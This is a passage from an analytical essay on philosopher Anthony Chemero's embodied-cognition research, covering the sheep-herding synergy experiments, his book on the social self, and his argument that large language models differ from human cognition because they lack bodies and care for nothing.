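Better measurements would probably not persuade Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, two prominent critics of extended cognition. They accept that people and tools affect each other, but deny that this makes the tool part of the thinking. Self-similar noise alone cannot refute them, since Favela and colleagues point out that heartbeats, coastlines and broccoli also have self-similar patterns. Chemero can reply that cognition just is the skilled guidance of behaviour, so any system that does the guiding is cognitive. This reply follows from the rest of his theory, so the experiments will mostly persuade people who already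 accept that theory.

### Herding sheep in pairs

At Cincinnati, Chemero worked with Patrick Nalepka and the psychologist Michael Richardson on a two-person version of the mouse game. They wanted to know whether two players could form a synergy, a group of parts temporarily coupled so that they act as one unit. Speech is a standard example. If something tugs on a speaker's jaw mid-word, the lips and tongue can compensate within about 20 milliseconds, so the right sound still comes out.

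In *Investigating Strategy Discovery and Coordination in a Novel Virtual Sheep Herding Game* (2015), Nalepka, Riehm and colleagues had 45 pairs of students stand on opposite sides of a table with a field projected on it. Each player moved a virtual sheepdog by hand, and the sheep wandered at random but fled from the dogs. Without talking, the pair had to keep three, five or seven sheep inside a circle for at least 70% of the last 45 seconds of a one-minute trial. One pair dropped out, and 31 of the other 44 managed the task eight times. Of these 31 pairs, 29 settled on the same strategy, which was not an obvious one. Both players swept back and forth in semicircles around the herd, either together or in opposition.

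Four numbers describe the positions of two hands on a table. If the hands move independently, all four vary separately, but if they are closely coupled, one pattern can account for most of the movement. That pattern accounted for more of the movement with seven sheep than with three or five, which Nalepka and colleagues interpreted as a stronger synergy. The sheep's behavior contributed to this, because tight sweeping pushed them into a slow clump, which made tight sweeping easier.

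This result shows that the players' movements were closely correlated, but a synergy like the one in the speech example also requires the parts to compensate for each other. Two strangers walking in time to the same band move in a correlated way without compensating for each other. To show a synergy in the full sense, an experimenter would have to disturb one player and see whether the other compensated.

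In *Herd Those Sheep* (2017), published in *Psychological Science*, the group studied how pairs find the strategy. At first every pair chased stray sheep, and each player mostly worked on one side of the field. Later many pairs discovered sweeping, which worked better.

The group also modelled the players. The model describes a player's position by distance from the centre of the circle and by an angle θ around it. If a sheep on the player's side strays too far out, the player heads for a point just beyond it. If all the sheep on that side are close in, the player keeps a fixed distance and begins to swing from side to side. *Hopf Bifurcations in Complex Multiagent Activity* (2020) classes this change as a Hopf bifurcation, the point at which a system that would have come to rest starts to oscillate. The partner's movements affect player 1 through the term

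(1 − ξ)(v₁ − v₂)[A − B(θ₁ − θ₂)²]

Here v is the speed at which a player's angle changes, A and B set the form and strength of the coupling, and ξ is 1 while player 1 is chasing a stray sheep and 0 otherwise. During a chase the whole term is zero, so player 1 ignores the partner. At other times the term pulls the players toward sweeping together or in opposition, much as the coupling in the Haken-Kelso-Bunz model does for two fingers.

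Players might have swept in semicircles only because the field had circles drawn on it. In *First Step is to Group Them*, Nalepka, Lamb and colleagues (2017) removed the circles and had 19 new pairs play in virtual reality. Five pairs never succeeded, nine mostly chased and five mostly swept. The sweepers kept the herd together for an average of 44.1 of the last 45 seconds, compared with 39.9 for the chasers. Ten simulated pairs that followed the model took 16.8 minutes to complete eight successful two-minute trials, close to the minimum of 16, while the two groups of human pairs averaged 26 and 30 minutes. But the researchers had designed the simulated players to sweep whenever the sheep were close in, so these players did not have to discover sweeping. The model is therefore better at explaining how a pair keeps sweeping than why only five of the 14 successful pairs thought of it.

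The group then used the model to build an artificial partner for people, which Nalepka, Lamb and colleagues describe in *Human social motor solutions for human-machine interaction in dynamical task contexts* (2019). They were interested in virtual and robotic agents that could help train people to work with others. People paired with the artificial partner did as well as pairs of people, and most did not realise that their partner was artificial. The artificial partner had no theory of what the other player was thinking, so good teamwork in this game does not require one, although people may still use one.

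Nalepka, Silva and colleagues (2021) note in *Task dynamics define the contextual emergence of human corralling behaviors* that some predators also encircle their prey when they hunt together. When different species arrive at the same solution, the researchers look for the reason in the task they share. This is plausible, but anyone who thought about how to contain a herd would probably decide to surround it too. In the 2015 experiment, a few players exaggerated their sweeps, apparently to show their partners what to do, though the partners did not immediately respond. Those players seem to have had an idea they wanted to communicate.

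### From synergies to the social self

During these years Chemero also wrote a textbook, *Phenomenology: An Introduction* (2015, second edition 2021), with Stephan Käufer, a philosopher at Franklin and Marshall. It runs from Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, through Heidegger, Merleau-Ponty and Sartre to Gibson and recent cognitive science. The book made the kinship Chemero had noticed as a graduate student part of a history of phenomenology. The mouse experiment fits at the end of that history because it was an attempt to test a phenomenologist's description with motion tracking.

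In *Intertwined Creatures* (2026), Chemero applies the idea of synergies to the self. He argues that the self is interwoven with its surroundings and with other people, and he rejects the view that a mind is private, invisible and sealed off from the world and other minds.

The book has three parts. Chemero begins with the problem of other minds, which asks how anyone could know that other people have minds if minds are hidden inside them. He rejects the assumption that minds are hidden. If a mind depends on a body acting in a shared world, a person who sees a friend wince and snatch her hand from a hot pan does not have to infer her pain from outward signs. He then turns to the embodied mind and the "intertwined self".

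In the second part, Chemero presents radical embodied cognitive science and then uses synergies to support his account of the self. The herding experiments show how such an argument can work. While two players sweep around the herd, neither one's movements make sense without the other's, and a model of the pair explains what a model of either player alone would miss. If much of life is like this, explanations that start from separate individuals leave out something essential.

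In the third part he discusses social ontology, the study of what groups and institutions are. In the book he also draws moral and political conclusions, using critical theory and feminist political theory, and connects them to AI. Philosophy journals often take a year or more to review a book, so its academic reception has barely begun.

It is hard to draw conclusions about selves from synergies. Two herders form a synergy for a minute or two, then put down their controllers and leave as the same two people. Infants and parents are a better case for Chemero because their coupling lasts for years and shapes who the child becomes. But his opponents can accept this and still say that a child needs other people to acquire a mind that is then her own. Critics responded similarly to the mouse example, granting that the tool affected the thinking but denying that the tool was part of the thinking.

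Synergies alone also don't support the political conclusions. Two boxers respond to each other at least as closely as two herders do, and a bully and his victim may shape each other for years. Even if selves are entirely social, deciding which ways of being intertwined are good for people requires a moral argument.

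## How did he come to write about large language models, and what does he argue?

Chemero began writing about neural networks in graduate school. The earliest conference paper on his CV is "Representations and the Status of Connectionism" (1995). Connectionists model the mind with networks of simple units, which they train by adjusting the strength of the connections between units until the outputs improve. Nobody writes rules or symbols into such a network, so philosophers disagreed about whether it contained mental representations. A large language model (LLM), such as the ones behind ChatGPT, is a very big network of the same general kind, trained mainly on text.

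At Franklin and Marshall, some of Chemero's students did projects that raised questions that came up again with LLMs. One project dealt with "symbol grounding", the problem of how words are connected to the things they are about. Someone who tried to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese would only get from one unknown word to another, and critics think LLMs are in much the same position.

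Dobromir Dotov, later Chemero's co-author on the mouse experiment, worked with two other students on "An embodied Turing test". In Alan Turing's original test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which, so having a body makes no difference. Chemero published a paper on the embodied version with Dotov and Neal Swisher in 2006. Later, in something like an embodied Turing test, most players took the artificial herding partner at Cincinnati for a person.

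### Smartphones and the naked brain

In *Technology may change cognition without necessarily harming it*, Cecutti, Chemero and Lee (2021) asked whether digital technology damages people's cognitive abilities in the long run. They found no clear evidence of lasting harm and suggested that the technology may be changing how people think. One study they cite, by Betsy Sparrow and colleagues, found that people remember a fact less well when they expect a computer to store it, but are better at remembering where to find it. Someone who counts only what is in the head will see this as a loss, while a believer in extended cognition can reply that the person and the computer together have lost nothing.

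Chemero was blunter in *Smart technology is not making us dumber* (2021), from the University of Cincinnati's press office, where he says that technology plus "a naked human brain" makes something smarter. His example is a phone that can find the way to the baseball stadium. Cecutti and Lee made the same case in a popular article, arguing that digital tools take over jobs such as remembering an appointment and leave people free to do more.

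All of this came before ChatGPT, and it may not apply to LLMs. The stadium example works because the driver wants to get to the stadium and has no interest in learning to read maps. A student who has an LLM write an essay also gets a finished product, but the essay was meant to make the student think.

### Two questions about intelligence

Chemero's main statement on LLMs is *LLMs differ from human cognition because they are not embodied*, a two-page comment that he published alone in *Nature Human Behaviour* in November 2023. He opens by separating the engineers' question of whether computers can be intelligent from the cognitive scientists' question of how humans and other animals manage to be intelligent.

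Both need a definition of intelligence. Chemero defines it as the ability to solve complex and cognitively demanding problems. He says this follows common usage and doesn't restrict intelligence to adult humans by definition. By this definition, the answer to the engineers' question has been "an emphatic 'yes'" for years, and LLMs are "the cherry on top of decades of technological innovation".

He adds apologies to Hubert Dreyfus and to Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who had published an essay called "There Is No A.I." that April. Dreyfus is the more surprising person for Chemero to disagree with. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he drew on Heidegger and Merleau-Ponty, the same philosophers who led Chemero to his own work, to argue that AI researchers would fail because human skill depends on a body and a situation. Chemero accepts much of Dreyfus's account of people but rejects his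 prediction about machines.

On the scientific question, he argues that LLMs "cannot replace all scientific theories of cognition", because a science of cognition has to study humans as embodied, social animals who live in material, cultural and technological surroundings. The word "all" makes this a modest claim, since it allows LLMs to replace some theories. They have already cast doubt on Chomsky's idea that nobody could learn grammar just from exposure to sentences. Chemero is unlikely to object to that, since he has compared Chomsky to intelligent design theorists.

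His references suggest where he would look instead. He cites *Linguistic Bodies* (2018), in which Ezequiel Di Paolo, Elena Cuffari and Hanne De Jaegher treat language as something that living bodies do together. He also cites Abeba Birhane and colleagues' 2022 study of the values in machine-learning research, which fits his emphasis on the culture that technology comes from.

### "They don't give a damn"

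In the University of Cincinnati press release *AI not intelligent like its maker*, Chemero says that LLMs need "much, much more training than humans get", often make things up, and don't know the meaning of what they say. He also says they will produce racist and sexist remarks with a little prodding. According to the release, their training data comes from the internet and shares the biases of the people who post there.

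AI developers call it "hallucinating" when a model makes something up. Chemero told the press office that "bullshitting" would be a better word, because LLMs neither know nor care whether what they say is true. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the term similarly, arguing that a liar must care about the truth to hide it, while a bullshitter is indifferent to it. If Chemero means the same thing, his remark that AI "can lie and BS like its maker" is inconsistent, because on his own account AI can bullshit but not lie.

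He also said that LLMs just keep adding the most statistically likely next word. This was a simplification in 2023 and is less accurate now. Models do produce text piece by piece, but developers also train them on people's preferences between answers and on problems whose solutions a computer can check. After this training, a model is no longer simply predicting how a text from the internet would continue. Chemero can still argue that the model, unlike its developers, doesn't care whether its answer is right.

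Chemero's main point is that LLMs "don't give a damn". He told the press office that humans care about their own survival and about the world because they are living beings who are always among other people. In his view, LLMs aren't really in the world, and nothing matters to them.

The phrase goes back to the philosopher John Haugeland, who wrote in 1979 that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn. (Chemero's references include *Giving a Damn*, a 2016 book of essays on Haugeland's work.) Haugeland was explaining why computers did not understand ordinary language. To follow a story about a man who hides an unpaid bill from his wife, a reader has to know what shame is like, and Haugeland thought only someone with a life of their own to be ashamed of could know that. LLMs can now easily summarise such stories, explain them and answer questions about them.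 Either they understand the stories without caring about anything, or understanding a story takes more than these abilities. Chemero does not have to choose, because he grants that the machines are intelligent and uses Haugeland's phrase only to say how people differ from them.

### Ability and explanation

How often a model makes things up is a matter of capability and varies from model to model. It also has less to do with bodies than some papers suggest, including *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025), which attributes some hallucinations to a lack of physical grounding. People have bodies and still make things up, and a model can become more accurate by checking its sources.

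The amount of training matters for a different reason, because it makes GPT-3 a poor model of how children learn to talk. Chemero cites a 1995 study by Betty Hart and Todd Risley of young American children's everyday experience, including how much talk they hear. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, repeat an estimate that GPT-3, a 2020 model, learned from the equivalent of 20,000 years of human reading, whereas a child talks fluently by the age of five. The comparison is a little unfair, because evolution has prepared the child's brain for learning language. But needing that much text doesn't limit what the model can do once it is trained. *The body in language, the language beyond the body* counts the missing body as partly a strength, since a model can take in text much faster than anyone can learn by acting.

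Whether LLMs know what their words mean depends on what knowing a meaning requires. The Conversation's *It takes a body to understand the world* gives the example of a paper sandwich wrapper. People know how the wrapper looks and feels, so they know they could scrunch it into a ball for a game of hoops or cover their hair with it. These possible uses are affordances, though the article doesn't use the term. But an LLM can list the same uses, so the example doesn't show that knowing them requires a body.

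*The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* makes a stronger claim than Chemero's. It argues that a speaker's intention settles whether "bank" refers to money or a river, and that because LLMs have no such intentions, their words have no meaning at all. Chemero says only that the LLM doesn't know what its words mean, so they can still mean something to the reader. *Six misconceptions about large language models* argues that predicting the next word and lacking a body don't make LLMs mere symbol manipulators, because current models show substantial functional understanding in bounded domains. It grants that they lack what human-like, experiential understanding would require. Chemero could accept nearly all of that.

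In 2026 AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. By Chemero's definition they were solving complex and cognitively demanding problems, which he had already said computers could do. The results are more awkward for people who had inferred that AI systems' abilities are limited because they lack bodies. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) argued that without lived experience LLMs cannot truly replicate human mathematical reasoning. One can defend this claim by stressing the words "human" and "replicate", but then it is no longer about which theorems a machine can prove.

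The results weaken Chemero's position somewhat, because abstract thought was already the weakest part of his case against representations. They show that mathematics at the highest level does not require hands, a pencil or a stake in survival. If he wants to claim that mathematicians depend on their bodies when they reason, he will have to study mathematicians, because he can no longer argue that mathematics is impossible without a body. He can reply that the machines learned from what people with bodies wrote. *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024) develops a similar idea. It agrees with Chemero that ChatGPT has no sensors or limbs, but says that this is neither new nor specific to LLMs, and it treats the written corpus and the underpaid workers who clean up the data as bodies of another kind.

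None of this makes an LLM a theory of how people think. An airliner flies better than a sparrow in most respects, but studying one wouldn't explain how sparrows fly. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses the work of Iris van Rooij and Olivia Guest, who call current AI systems "decoys" for psychologists because psychologists may mistake success at a task for evidence of human-like cognition. This is the best support for what Chemero wrote in 2023, and it gets stronger as the machines improve, because the mistake becomes more tempting.

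But his argument also becomes harder to test. If machines that care about nothing can do whatever people can do, caring has to show up somewhere other than in the results. It might show in how little experience people need, or in how people choose their own problems while an LLM mostly works on the ones it is given. Chemero would need to say which differences he expects to last, and his definition of intelligence doesn't help him do this.

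### Would a robot body help?

An obvious reply to Chemero is that engineers could give a model a body. In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?*, Chalmers (2023) points out that engineers already train some models on images as well as text, and others to control bodies. He thinks such systems have elements of sensory and bodily grounding, and recommends building more of it in virtual worlds, where this is easier.

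SayCan, a Google robot from 2022, shows how this can work. The robot has a fixed list of skills, such as finding a sponge or picking up a can. When someone tells it that they have spilled a drink, it gives each skill a score:

score = P(skill is useful, given the request) × P(skill succeeds, given the current scene)

The language model supplies the first number, and the second comes from what the robot has learned by practising. Suppose it gives 0.5 to fetching a vacuum cleaner and 0.4 to fetching a sponge. No vacuum cleaner is in sight, so fetching one has a 0.02 chance of success, while fetching a sponge has a 0.9 chance. Multiplying each pair of numbers gives scores of 0.01 and 0.36, so the robot chooses the sponge.

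The engineers called the second number an affordance. It depends on both the scene and the robot's abilities, as Chemero's definition requires. But the robot computes the number internally and then consults it, so this approach seems to treat affordances as representations, a view that he and Turvey had rejected in 2007.

In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), the AI researcher Murray Shanahan urged caution about SayCan, a system that connects a language model to a robot arm. The model had learned from text alone before it was connected to the arm. People learn to talk while doing things with other people in a shared world, so a robot like this still uses language very differently from a person.

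In the blog post *Embodied Cognition and the Tokenverse*, Congdon (2025) argues that a software agent such as Claude Code extends its cognition much as people do when it writes itself to-do lists and hands difficult sums to a code interpreter. He gives only a "lukewarm 'maybe'" on whether the environment is part of its thinking, since one can still draw a clear line between the LLM and its surroundings, and he leans firmly against calling it embodied. Chemero's test for extended cognition was whether the parts are so closely coupled that no such line makes sense, so he would probably be stricter than Congdon about the to-do lists.

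Better robots might meet that test, but they would not meet the one in the press release, because a robot with cameras and arms still has no survival to care about. Even if it had to keep its battery charged, somebody could recharge it after it ran flat, whereas an animal that has starved to death cannot be revived. On this reading, Chemero's argument depends mainly on life, and the body matters because living things have one. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist, takes a related view in Noema's *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, where he ties consciousness to life and not to computation.

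This argument is in tension with Chemero's earlier work. The insect-like robots that impressed him as a student had bodies and were closely coupled to their surroundings, but they didn't give a damn either. If he learned something from them about how animals manage without representations, then a machine can be a useful model of cognition without caring about anything. He could reply that the robots were models of walking and steering, and that language requires more. That would be reasonable, but he would then need to explain at what point cognition requires caring.

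### How much can text teach?

Some researchers doubt that the missing body makes so much difference, because people have written a great deal about bodies. *From text to motion* describes an experiment in which GPT-4 controlled a humanoid robot called Alter3. To make the robot pretend to take a selfie, GPT-4 broke the act into ten steps, including a beaming smile, and turned them into code that moved the robot. It could also make the robot imitate a ghost, all without extra training. But a mime can follow a script, and Chemero's theory is mainly about movements like catching a ball, in which a person has to keep adjusting to where the ball is.

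Xu and colleagues ran a more systematic test. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate 4,442 English words on scales that psychologists had used with people. Some scales covered emotion or how easily one can picture what a word refers to. Others covered how far people experience it through a particular sense or by moving a particular part of the body. The researchers then calculated how closely the models' ratings tracked human ones, with a score of 1 meaning that both ranked the words identically.

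| Scales | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion, salience and mental imagery (median) | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Senses and movement (median) | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Vision only | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Foot and leg only | 0.38 | 0.58 |

This seems to be what a believer in embodiment would expect, since the models did worst where the body matters most. GPT-4's developers had trained it on images as well as text, and its largest improvements over GPT-3.5 were on the scales most closely related to vision. But the two models also differed in ways the developers did not disclose, so the images may not fully explain the improvement. The human ratings were also public, so some could have been in the training text.

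The comparison with individual people is less favorable to Chemero's view. GPT-4's ratings for touch, taste and hand movements matched individual people's ratings about as well as those people's ratings matched one another, although it has never tasted anything. Chemero could reply, correctly, that rating "lemon" highly for taste is not the same as tasting one, and could add that his claim was never about ratings. But the result does show that much of what people learn through their bodies is also available second-hand.

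The usual form of this debate doesn't quite fit Chemero's view. Trott's *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 1)* distinguishes a strong view, on which people can't understand language without simulating the relevant experience, from a weak one, on which such simulation only accompanies understanding. If the weak view is right, an LLM's lack of a body matters less. But simulating a kick when reading "kick" involves a mental representation, so Chemero has reason to reject both views. Evidence for simulation therefore wouldn't support his theory, which could also survive evidence against it.

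### Since 2023

Chemero has said less about LLMs since then than one might expect. He spoke to the University of Cincinnati's AI club in January 2025 on "Embodiment and Artificial Intelligence". He also helped win a grant from the National Endowment for the Humanities for a Center for Explainable, Ethical, and Trustworthy AI. The University of Cincinnati's *UC to launch center focused on ethical AI* (2025) puts the award at $498,430 and names Andre Curtis-Trudel, an assistant professor of philosophy, as director. Chemero's CV lists him as a co-principal investigator, while the university's research directory lists him as a collaborator and puts the award at $406,103.

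The centre studies the ethics of AI and its place in society rather than the technology itself. In the University of Cincinnati's *Humanities focused AI center launches at UC* (2025), Curtis-Trudel lists misinformation, cybercrime and mental health crises among the concerns. Chemero himself appears to have taken no public position on AI risk or on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

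The description of *Intertwined Creatures* on NetGalley, a site that offers early copies to reviewers, says that the case for a social self is urgent "especially in the age of AI". Chemero's theory raises the question of whether chatbots shape the people who use them, which the 2023 comment leaves open. If people become who they are through those they live with, a teenager who talks to an LLM for hours every day may be shaped by it, whether or not it cares about anything.
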